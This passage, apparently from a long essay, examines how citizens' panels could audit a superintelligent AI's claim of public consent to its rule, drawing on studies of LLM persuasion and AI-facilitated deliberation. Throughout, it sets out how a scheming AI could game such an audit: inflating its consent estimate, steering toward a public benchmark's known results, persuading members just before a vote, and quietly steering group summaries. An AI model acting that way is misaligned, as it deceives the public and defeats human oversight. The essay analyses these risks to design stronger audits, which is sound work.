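*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no difference on average between AI and human persuaders. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, cited in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference in influence on attitudes.

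Six months later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI was clearly more persuasive than human experts, based on 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The experts included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. They chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The AI still moved people about five points further than the experts did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). In a separate test with real money, the AI raised nearly three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

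These results are compatible. A *g* near zero means that AI was about as persuasive as people, whereas the large effects in the Science study came from comparing AI with no persuasion at all. Hölbling and colleagues also stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and the newest model they covered was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

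Another finding by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggests that the format matters. They gave the experts a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. The coached experts still lost to the unrestricted AI, but they tied with a version that had to write at human speed and length. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from producing more information in the same time, which a single message of fixed length doesn't allow. Spoken sessions with equal time for each side, like those the Irish assembly held for campaign groups, would also remove much of this advantage, but private text chats between panel members and the AI would restore it.

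Studies do not all agree on the effect of format. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic AI message. Their result on tailoring nearly agrees with the Science study. The disagreement on conversation may be smaller than it seems, because a three-point advantage is easy to miss without a very large sample.

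### How long the effect lasts

A month after the first experiment in the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the Nature study, about a third of the effect remained. At those rates, a nine-point shift would shrink to three or four points.

The fading of this effect is little help to a panel that votes on the last afternoon, when the effect would be at full strength. An AI seeking approval would try to speak to members shortly before the vote. Organisers could survey members again a month later, but a fall in support would not prove that the AI had misled anyone, because people probably also forget some of what they learn from an honest briefing.

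The averages also hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their opinion after every message. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped, 44 finished only about four points from where they began. The other 40 moved by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. An auditor who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that everyone had shifted moderately.

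Panel members would also deal with the AI repeatedly and might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. The adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

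When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, though statistically the two were about equally persuasive. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

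Members of a panel auditing an AI are like the participants who got no feedback, because nobody can tell them the next day whether the AI's claims about life under its rule were correct. The AI could give them feedback on smaller matters that they can check, but a good record there might make them easier to mislead. In the version of the experiment with feedback, advisers that had been right four times in a row could still argue people out of a correct answer on the fifth question.

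### Labels and warnings

One precaution is to tell people they are talking to a machine. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that labelling political arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive.

People may be easier to persuade in conversation when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI's opinions were fixed or not real opinions at all, so they saw little point in trying to change them.

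Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them doesn't fully protect people either. According to Nature Asia, participants in the Nature study knew this, and their views still shifted. Members of an audit panel would already know that they were dealing with an AI that wanted their approval, so a label would add no information.

A warning about bias seems to work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they held a mistaken view. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they were warned that it was politically biased. But the researchers had told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to deceive anyone, so the warning helped people keep their mistaken views. A panel that heard the same warning might discount an AI's true statements along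 with its misleading ones.

### Comparing AI's influence with deliberation

An AI can change people's opinions without harming them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. If an AI tells a panel something true and important, the resulting shift is part of the considered opinion that the panel is trying to measure. It is difficult to tell such a shift from one caused by manipulation.

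DeliberationBench compares AI chats with deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues took its 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.

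Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too, whether they were about politics or about chatbots. This did not hold for the control group, who had talked about travel, so chatbot use alone can't explain it.

This suggests that the influence was mostly benign. If ten minutes with a chatbot moves opinion in the same directions as balanced briefings and debate do, the most likely reason is that the chatbot supplies some of the same facts and considerations. The test is also attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which opinions are correct, as long as they agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change someone's mind.

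However, the chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which the polls had reduced by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Opinions in general became slightly more spread out after the chats, although the difference from the travel group was not quite statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a person with opposing views would not do, but they did not test this.

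Participants rated GPT-5 well below most of the other models on qualities such as being compelling and enjoyable, yet it changed their opinions about as much as those models did. An auditor would therefore learn little about how much an AI had affected panel members by asking whether they liked or trusted it.

A good score on this test may not be enough to certify the AI that a panel is auditing. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to do well on it, because a model could produce the same changes of opinion by different means. The six models they tested had no obvious reason to imitate the polls, but an AI that needed the certificate would. The proposals and results are public, so it could steer people towards the polls' results on all 65 proposals and behave differently on any other.

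The AI could even pass while pushing every answer in the same direction. Suppose the polls moved support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and the AI moves it by +3, +2 and +1. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the AI has added two points to each proposal. If all three would give AI more power, this is the bias an auditor is looking for. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the company behind the model. This would catch the bias on questions that a poll had covered.

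If an auditor had a deliberative poll on whether an AI should rule, and the AI had not influenced it, the auditor could compare the result directly with the AI's 70% figure and would hardly need the benchmark.

### From ten minutes to several weekends

Tadepalli finds no evidence of mass persuasion by AI outside the laboratory, although every political campaign can now use the technology. One reason may be that few people want to discuss politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a summary of a news feature in Science, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. This reluctance would not protect a citizens' assembly, because its members have agreed to spend days listening.

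The experiments do show that an AI needs no extraordinary powers to spoil an audit. Suppose 52% of a panel would accept the AI's rule after a fair briefing, and the AI then talks to everyone privately. When Grok 4 argued in favour of a policy in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, it won over about 17% of those who had been against it, and no other model did worse. At that rate, support on the panel would become

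0.52 + 0.48 × 0.17 ≈ 0.60

which is enough to reach the 60% bar. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 26%, it would be almost 65%. People who still say no after a full briefing may be more stubborn than people answering an online survey, so these figures could be too high. On the other hand, the models date from 2025, and the AI in the example is far more capable.

The people Moore and colleagues studied changed their views mostly early on, so the effect of a ten-minute chat shouldn't be multiplied by the number of hours a panel meets. Over several weekends, panel members would also hear opponents, have time to reflect and discuss what they had heard with each other, and AI may influence groups differently from individuals. But members might also come to depend on the AI, or grow tired of arguing with it. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI spends weeks trying to persuade the same randomly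 selected panel.

The results also give little idea of how persuasive a superintelligence would be. In the Science study, ten times the computing power added 1.6 points, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues project that a hundredfold increase would add 3.2. These small gains offer little reassurance, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than 3.2 points without any increase in size. The trend also describes systems that persuade largely by saying a lot. The coached experts' tie suggests that, word for word, those systems did not argue much better than the best people. A superintelligence might, and limiting it to human speed and length would then protect a panel much less.

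## Experiments with AI inside the deliberating group

An AI can influence a panel without arguing for anything, by chairing the discussions, summarising what members have said, or drafting the statement they vote on. These roles look more neutral than persuasion. Several experiments have tested AI in them, mostly with small groups of strangers who met online for a few minutes.

### AI-written group statements

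The best-known system for drafting a group's conclusions is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

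Group members never talk to each other. Each writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each election has 16 drafts, and the real members then rank four of the winners. They criticise the top statement in writing, and the system produces revised versions for another vote.

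Members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus, not professionals like the facilitators of the French conventions. Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it didn't change when people simply read one another's opinions. Groups that preferred the human's statement converged in a similar way, so having a mediator of any kind may be the cause.

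The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023, with no experts and no fact-finding. Even so, on five of the nine questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

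Tessler and colleagues tested whether the AI's bias had caused these shifts by checking whether opinion moved further in groups whose statements leaned further to one side. They found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could easily miss a slant that was the same in every group, and the assembly had no comparison group that deliberated without the AI.

A different objection is that the machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Even an honest statement could mislead an auditor, though. A whole panel might endorse "We would accept the AI's rule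 only if it respected our rights", although 45% of members doubted that it ever would. An auditor needs to count those members, and a statement written to win everyone's approval tends to leave out their doubts.

A summary of many opinions is also hard to check. A later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that a statement combining 1,000 opinions might rest on some that the AI had invented. It suggests that the AI work in stages, first writing a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. People could compare their table's statement with what they had written. However, if one person at every table held the same objection, each table's statement might drop it as a lone view, and the final statement would then leave out an objection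 held by 100 people.

### Steering in the charity experiment

The virtual assembly could not show what the same people would have concluded without an AI. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment that included discussions without an AI. Its 879 participants (846 different people, since a few took part twice) helped divide $7,200 among nine real charities.

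Participants worked in groups of three. Each person privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it with the others in a five-minute text chat, and then privately divided it again. Every group did this three times, with different charities each time. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the real donations.

The first study, with 68 groups, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as hasty agreement and usually responded with a question. Both AIs had instructions to be neutral and introduce no ideas of their own. The table shows results from the second study.

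| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in members' number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
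| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The main outcome measured was agreement, and neither AI changed it significantly. There was little room for improvement, because at least half the groups without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

Parisi and colleagues measured steering as the average final share that members gave each charity with an AI present, minus the average without one. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and they had chosen the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, not in the money going to one charity. Nine charities and two AIs made 18 comparisons, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women were well below that threshold, at *p* < 0.001.

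This result still calls for caution, for two reasons. The researchers used a standard *t*-test, which assumes independent data points, but members of the same group usually ended up agreeing. If the test counted each member separately and all three always gave identical answers, a result that just reached *p* = 0.001 would have a correct *p* of about 0.06. The measure also ignores what members wanted before they talked, so some of the gap could exist because the groups that discussed this charity with an AI happened to like it less from the start.

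The transcripts suggest how the AIs could steer a group. The AIs tended to repeat splits that members had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal look like the natural starting point. In one group, one member had given two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%, while another had given the orphans nothing. Gemini mentioned the second member's split in five messages over 86 seconds, and in the last it announced that everyone had agreed to that split. The group might have chosen it anyway, since all three members preferred the animals.

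In another transcript, a member wanted 20% for a rainforest charity but typed the numbers in a confusing order and then clarified them. GPT-5 mini still counted the member's preference as 40% when it averaged the group's positions, so it proposed 21% for the rainforest instead of the correct 14%. Time ran out four seconds later.

These AIs had no stake in the result, but an AI with a stake could steer a group by choosing whose proposal to repeat, even if all its summaries were accurate.

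### Why satisfied members prove little

Participants in the charity experiment were equally satisfied with and without an AI, so asking them how they felt would not have revealed the steering. If anything, their comments would have reassured an auditor, because nearly 200 of the answers explaining a preference for one of the AIs praised it for including everyone. But members' contributions were about as unequal with an AI as without one, and they wrote slightly fewer messages with one.

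The paper's abstract also says that participants reported greater trust in the process when the AIs steered it. But the published questionnaire has no question about trust, and the closest ratings, for satisfaction and feeling heard, were no higher with an AI.

Participants did report preferring discussions with an AI, but this preference may be weaker than it sounds. In 239 answers, people who preferred the discussion without an AI gave as a reason that the group already agreed. If those answers came from 239 different people, at most 65% of the 675 participants preferred a discussion with either AI. Two of the three discussions had an AI, so people choosing at random would have picked one of those two 67% of the time.

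The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that steering makes people trust a process more. But it suggests that people may not notice when they are being steered, so their satisfaction with an audit is poor evidence that it was free of steering.

Splitting the panel at random, as in the earlier test of two sets of speakers, would give better evidence but require many people. If only one half had an AI facilitator and the AI moved that half's vote by 5.5 percentage points, the auditor would need about 1,300 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if members' answers were independent.

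### Groups with a right answer to find

There is no correct way to divide money among good causes, so nobody can say whether giving less to the Global Fund for Women made the groups' decisions better or worse. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 138 groups of three a problem with a right answer.

Each group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Every candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional, and the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. All three members could see four of a candidate's ratings, and each member could see two more that the others couldn't. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so they had to pool what they knew.

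The AI had no access to the ratings. It followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member, or argue against an agreement that seemed to be forming too soon. Some groups shared one AI, and in others each member had a private one. Without an AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with a shared AI. The result with private AIs was the same as with a shared one.

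Because the problem had a right answer, Córdova and colleagues could show that the AI improved the groups' decisions, not just changed them. But a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with an AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from members conforming to others in the group who were right. Such conformity would have helped in the experiment, but in an audit it could remove the dissent the auditor is trying to measure.

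Members rated the quality of their discussions about the same with or without an AI. Their ratings did not reflect a real improvement, just as the ratings in the charity experiment did not reflect the steering. Members also preferred the shared AI to the private ones, although the two worked equally well.

A larger experiment found no such improvement. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five each chose a city to host a sporting event. Groups with an AI facilitator brought up about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without one, and all five members contributed a new fact in 61% of groups instead of 39%. But 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of groups with an untrained human facilitator. These differences in choosing the best city could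 easily be due to chance.

The design may explain the conflict. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, every member started with facts that favoured the same wrong city, so the group had to overturn a shared first impression. Their AI, the older model GPT-4o, sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed help, and was not instructed to challenge early agreement. Collecting more facts evidently wasn't enough, because many groups brought up enough facts to identify the best city and still chose another.

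Some of a panel's work resembles these problems. If members had each read a different part of the document setting out an AI's powers, a facilitator could help them work out together whether voters could dismiss the AI. But there is no answer key for whether they would accept its rule. The AI under audit would also know more about the subject than the one in the hiring experiment did. As facilitator, it could challenge early agreement only when the group was about to refuse, and members would see this as ordinary facilitation.

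### Trials closer to a real panel

Simpler software has run much longer discussions. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a platform they developed for deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. The platform manages the speaker queue, keeps the group to its agenda and privately encourages quiet members to speak.

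A Finnish trial randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a software platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal mostly supported this finding, though both studies are still under review. They suggest that software can take over a moderator's routine work without greatly changing the result. The platform's ability to suggest arguments the group has hardly discussed deserves more suspicion, because whoever controls the list of arguments would have some control over the discussion.

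In Germany, researchers tested a chatbot in a real citizens' assembly on democratic participation in a medium-sized town. According to *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* (Blank, 2026), members could ask the chatbot about what the experts had told them whenever they liked, and its database contained the experts' own material. In an article from the team's university, the University of Wuppertal, Blank says that some people don't dare to ask questions in front of an audience, and that the way experts present their knowledge can affect members' attitudes.

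A chatbot could help with both problems. Restricting it to the experts' material also limits what it can invent, but it still selects which parts to use in each answer, and members who ask privately may get different answers. Tessler and colleagues see promise in an AI "expert on tap", but they warn in their 2026 assessment that one-to-one coaching that builds rapport carries an added risk of manipulation.

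An experiment in Finland in spring 2026 should help to separate the effects of AI briefing from those of AI drafting. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues had about 400 students deliberate on the use of AI in higher education. Some used AI to learn about the subject, some to bring their views together, some for both and some for neither. If opinions about AI became more favourable only among those who learned from it, the briefing would be the likely cause. The experiment is unusually relevant because students used AI to help them judge AI.

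Neither team has made its results public. The abstracts describe the designs and questions, but not whether the German chatbot influenced members or how the four Finnish groups differed.

### People who might stay away

Announcing that an AI will help could change who joins a panel. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as choosing topics, summarising and checking facts. Each person saw six tasks, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. People were less willing to take part when an AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse.

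Willingness fell by only 0.30 points on average, or about 0.15 standard deviations, but the drop was concentrated among people sceptical of AI. By the study's estimates, willingness would fall by about 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average about AI's risks, and by only 0.04 for someone two points less worried. People minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking, but they disliked having an AI summarise and organise arguments, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does.

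The survey's respondents were reacting to short descriptions, and they might have felt differently after trying the system. Participants in the other experiments had tried it, but they had also agreed to take part. Someone invited to a citizens' assembly is in the same position as the survey's respondents, because they must decide whether to take part before seeing how the AI behaves.

In an audit, this reluctance would favour the AI. Suppose that 55% of the public would accept its rule after deliberating, and that the invitation mentions AI facilitators. If this makes the other 45% one-fifth less likely to volunteer and has no effect on anyone else, the share of volunteers who would accept is

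0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 0.60

which reaches the 60% bar before the AI has facilitated anything.

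## Proposed safeguards, and what to do when panel and AI disagree

Several published proposals could help an auditor limit an AI's influence over a panel. Each deals with part of the problem of testing a superintelligence's claim about consent, though none was designed for that purpose.

### Checking simulated citizens against real ones

Real panels are too slow and expensive to settle every question of values that an AI faces. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggests training a language model to imitate them. Developers would pay people from many backgrounds to deliberate on hard questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and would record the discussions. Each participant would also write a page or two about their upbringing, politics and moral convictions. The model would learn to use each description to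 reproduce what that person said. It could then simulate a deliberation on a new question among people with any mix of backgrounds.

The Korean simulations used untrained role-play and five facts per person, so they did not test this method. Training on real deliberations might make the agents less alike. But Leike expected trouble with simulating how people change their minds as they learn, which matters most in a consent estimate. He also thought the model might do badly on rare opinions.

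His way of measuring success is the most useful part for an auditor. He thinks the best test is whether a simulated panel reaches the same decision as a real one, although this is also the most expensive. He would keep running it, using descriptions of real people whom organisers could bring together. An AI's consent estimate would then come with a record of its past errors.

However, Leike would also have an AI write the real panels' briefings, in a neutral style like Wikipedia's, and help facilitate the panels. If the simulation and the real panel both got their facts from the same AI, they might agree because they shared its mistakes. Some of the comparison panels would therefore have to work without that AI.

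Leike does not want simulations to replace people in important decisions, and he admits that nobody could be held accountable for a simulated panel's verdict. In their essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation.

### Dividing the work among panels

In ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot set the agenda for the popular assembly. Courts of 501 or more, also chosen by lot, could overrule the assembly's decrees but could not pass laws. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, proposes a modern version with six kinds of body:

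| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses the subjects |
| Interest Panels | About a dozen volunteers each, who draft proposals |
| Review Panel | About 150 people serving perhaps three years, who hear experts and write the final bill |
| Policy Jury | At least 400 people, who hear both sides and vote |
| Rules Council | Sets the procedures for the others |
| Oversight Council | Judges whether the staff are fair, and can dismiss them |

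East Belgium separates only the first of these jobs from the rest. Under Bouricius's plan, an AI that had persuaded the people drafting the proposal would still have to persuade a jury that had no part in drafting it.

The jury would also reduce two of the errors in a panel's estimate. Service would last no more than about a week and be nearly compulsory, as in a criminal court, so who volunteers would skew the estimate much less. Jurors would vote by secret ballot without discussing the case, so their answers would not grow alike as they do in a discussion group. But jurors also could not help one another notice what was missing from the presentations.

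Bouricius worries that permanent staff might slant the presentations they write to suit themselves, and he proposes the Oversight Council as a safeguard. It would be a poor one if a single AI served as staff to all six bodies, including the council that was supposed to watch it, because the bodies would no longer be truly separate.

### Who commissions the panel, and for what

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, focus on who sponsors the evaluation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to their systems as employees have. Landemore and Tang welcome this but don't think it can reassure a rival company or government, because the companies would hire the evaluators and define the risks they looked for. They want a witness all sides could believe,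 so they propose a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world and independent of AI companies and national governments.

This would fix the conflict of interest in the companies' own forums, but it wouldn't give the assembly its own source of facts. Its members would presumably learn what was happening inside the companies from the evaluators.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a representative council of 100 Americans who would serve two-year terms and select three constitutions for AI systems. They would choose from a pool supplied partly by the leading companies, after a three-month briefing compiled by experts from government and industry. The council would look independent and hold the vote, but outsiders, including industry, would control most of its agenda and its briefing.

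The consent assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose for personal data would decide whether people consent and on what conditions. One problem they want to solve is that companies collect data for one purpose and later use it for another, such as training AI models, which the original consent never covered. An AI's powers could likewise expand beyond what people consented to. A panel that accepted an AI's rule over hospitals could state that its answer didn't extend to the police and would lapse after three years.

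Panels also suit some questions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using them to set values beforehand and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, since this takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance. Such limits would be valuable if an AI claimed there was no time to ask anyone.

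The division is sensible, but an audit of consent involves both questions of values and technical questions. Whether people should accept an AI's rule is a question of values, but many people's answer would depend on what would happen to them under that rule, which is a technical question. Reviewers of an institution's conduct would likewise need somebody to tell them what it had done. A panel that leaves the technical part to specialists therefore still depends on them.

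### One audit with four briefings

None of these proposals measures how far a panel's answer depends on who briefed it. An experiment could. Suppose the AI claims that 70% would consent, the bar is 60%, and an auditor recruits 2,280 people, about a third as many as took part in Meta's 2022 forum. A lottery assigns them to four sets of panels:

- In the first set, the AI under audit writes the briefing and answers questions.
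- In the second, human specialists do so. They may read the AI's documents and question it beforehand.
- In the third, a rival AI does so.
- In the fourth, no AI takes part. Members receive the legal text setting out the AI's powers and hear witnesses who have prepared without any AI's help.

All four sets get the same question, the same timetable and human facilitators. A lottery assigns volunteers to the sets, so those wary of AI should be spread about evenly. The skew in who volunteers should then affect every set about equally, and the auditor can attribute any difference between sets that is too large to be chance to the briefing.

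With 570 people in each set, in groups of ten whose members influence one another as much as in the earlier calculations, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two sets. Suppose these are the results:

| Who gave the briefing | Would consent, on arrival | Would consent, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The AI under audit | 51% | 71% |
| Human specialists | 52% | 58% |
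| A rival AI | 50% | 55% |
| No AI | 51% | 54% |

An auditor who had run only the first set would have reported that the AI's 70% was almost exactly right. The other three sets are all below the threshold, and the differences among them could be due to chance. The AI's panels and the specialists' differ by 13 points, well outside the margin of error of about seven points.

The gap shows that the answer depends on the briefing, but it doesn't show whether the AI informed or misled its panels. To find out, the auditor could give the specialists and the rival AI a full record of what the AI had said and a month to examine it.

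The panels would then meet again. Those the AI had briefed would hear the replies. If their support fell from 71% to about 58%, that support had probably depended on hearing only one side. The panels briefed by the specialists would hear the AI's claims that the specialists had confirmed. If their support rose to about 70%, the AI had informed people and its estimate was sound.

Many of a superintelligence's claims might be impossible for anyone else to check. The auditor could then report only that consent lay between 54% and 71%, depending on whether people believed those claims. This range is more useful than a single figure because it shows the public what they would be taking on trust.

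It would also help to know how much results vary with ordinary human briefings. If panels briefed by different teams of specialists regularly ended up 10 points apart, a 13-point gap would be less suspicious. If three teams each briefed 190 people, the comparison would detect only differences of about 17 points or more, so it would need more people or many repetitions.

The auditor should also decide beforehand which figure counts. One strict rule would require at least 60% support under every briefing. If true support were 70% under all four, the claim would almost certainly pass. If it were 58% under three of them, and the AI had persuaded its own panels to raise their support to 75%, the claim would have about a 1% chance of passing. But a claim that was true by a small margin, with 62% support under every briefing, would fail about 60% of the time, because an unlucky result under any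 one briefing would be enough to fail it.

### What the four briefings would miss

The experiment can detect only influence that differs between the panels. Suppose the AI spends five years answering the public's questions, writing much of what people read and advising their doctors and teachers, and this raises support for being governed by it from 45% to 65%. All four sets of panels would then begin with about 65% support. They might all stay there, in which case the AI would pass the strict rule with no spread between panels.

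Surveys from before the AI reached the public would show that opinion had moved, but not whether it had moved for a good reason, such as the AI having served people well. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid the AI wouldn't settle this either, since the two groups probably disagreed about AI to begin with. If the AI were released to different regions in random order, the auditor could compare regions that got it earlier with those that got it later. It would be most reliable to hold the first audit before the AI has talked to the public at all, and to keep the results as a baseline.

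The four sources of information might also be less independent than they look. Specialists may have learned much of what they know from the AI. The rival may have trained on text the AI wrote, or may want AIs in general to have more power, in which case it is no real competitor. Members of the panels without AI could consult one on their phones at home. Each of these would narrow the spread, which would make the audit less informative even though its results looked more reassuring.

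The four sets would also share any slant in the question, such as offering only the AI's rule or the present disorder as options. To detect this, the auditor would have to vary the question as well as the briefing, which would require several times as many people.

### If the AI says 70% and the panel says 58%

Suppose the auditor gets a figure of 58% from the panels and 70% from the AI. On hundreds of earlier questions, the AI's forecasts of considered opinion had a typical error (standard deviation) of two points. A panel's typical error is five points, including both chance and skew among the volunteers.

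If both errors are honest and independent, the most accurate estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its squared error:

(70/2² + 58/5²) / (1/2² + 1/5²) ≈ 68.3

The panel has lowered the estimate by less than two points. Even if nobody on the panel had consented, the formula would still give 60.3%, which is above the bar, so the AI could not fail an audit that used this formula.

Always believing the panel would avoid this but subject the decision to all of the panel's random error. If the true share were 62%, a panel with a typical error of five points would land below the 60% bar about a third of the time, and if the true share were 58%, it would land above the bar equally often. When the true share is near the bar, the decision would depend partly on luck, even when an honest AI could have told the public the answer.

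The formula takes the AI's two-point error from questions on which the AI had nothing to gain, but the auditor's main worry is that the AI is lying about this one. Suppose the auditor thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the AI has inflated its figure, and that if it has, the true share is probably around 55%, give or take five points. A panel result of 58% would be unlikely if the AI's estimate of 70% were honest, but unsurprising if it were inflated. By Bayes' rule, that result raises the chance of inflation from 10% to about 48%. A panel result of 66% would have lowered it to about 3%.

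A panel can therefore be much less accurate than the AI and still be worth holding, because it can expose a large lie, though it is unlikely to expose a small one. It also can't establish how suspicious the auditor should be at the start. If the auditor had begun with a 1% chance of inflation, the same 58% would have raised it only to about 8%. Accurate forecasts about road pricing wouldn't justify starting so low, since a scheming AI would get those right too. Stronger grounds would have to come from outside the panel, such as tests of the AI's honesty when it could gain by lying.

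The simplest rule that uses both sources is to require the panel's and the AI's estimates of support to each pass the threshold. A claim then fails if the panel finds 58% support, whatever the AI estimates, or if the AI estimates 52%, even when the panel finds 65%. An AI that wants to rule has no obvious reason to understate its support, so a low estimate from it would deserve attention. After a disagreement, the AI's authority stays as it was, and the auditor publishes the briefings and members' reasons and convenes a new panel. If the true share were 70%, a single panel would wrongly block an honest AI only about 2% of the time. Most wrong refusals would involve claims that were only narrowly true.

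### Refusing and certifying

This rule gives the panel the power to refuse. Whether the panel's approval should also be enough for the AI to take office, which would give it the power to certify, depends on how bad a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal would be.

Suppose an AI's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a panel approves 85% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After the panel approves, the chance that the claim is true is

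0.85 / (0.85 + 0.20) = 0.81

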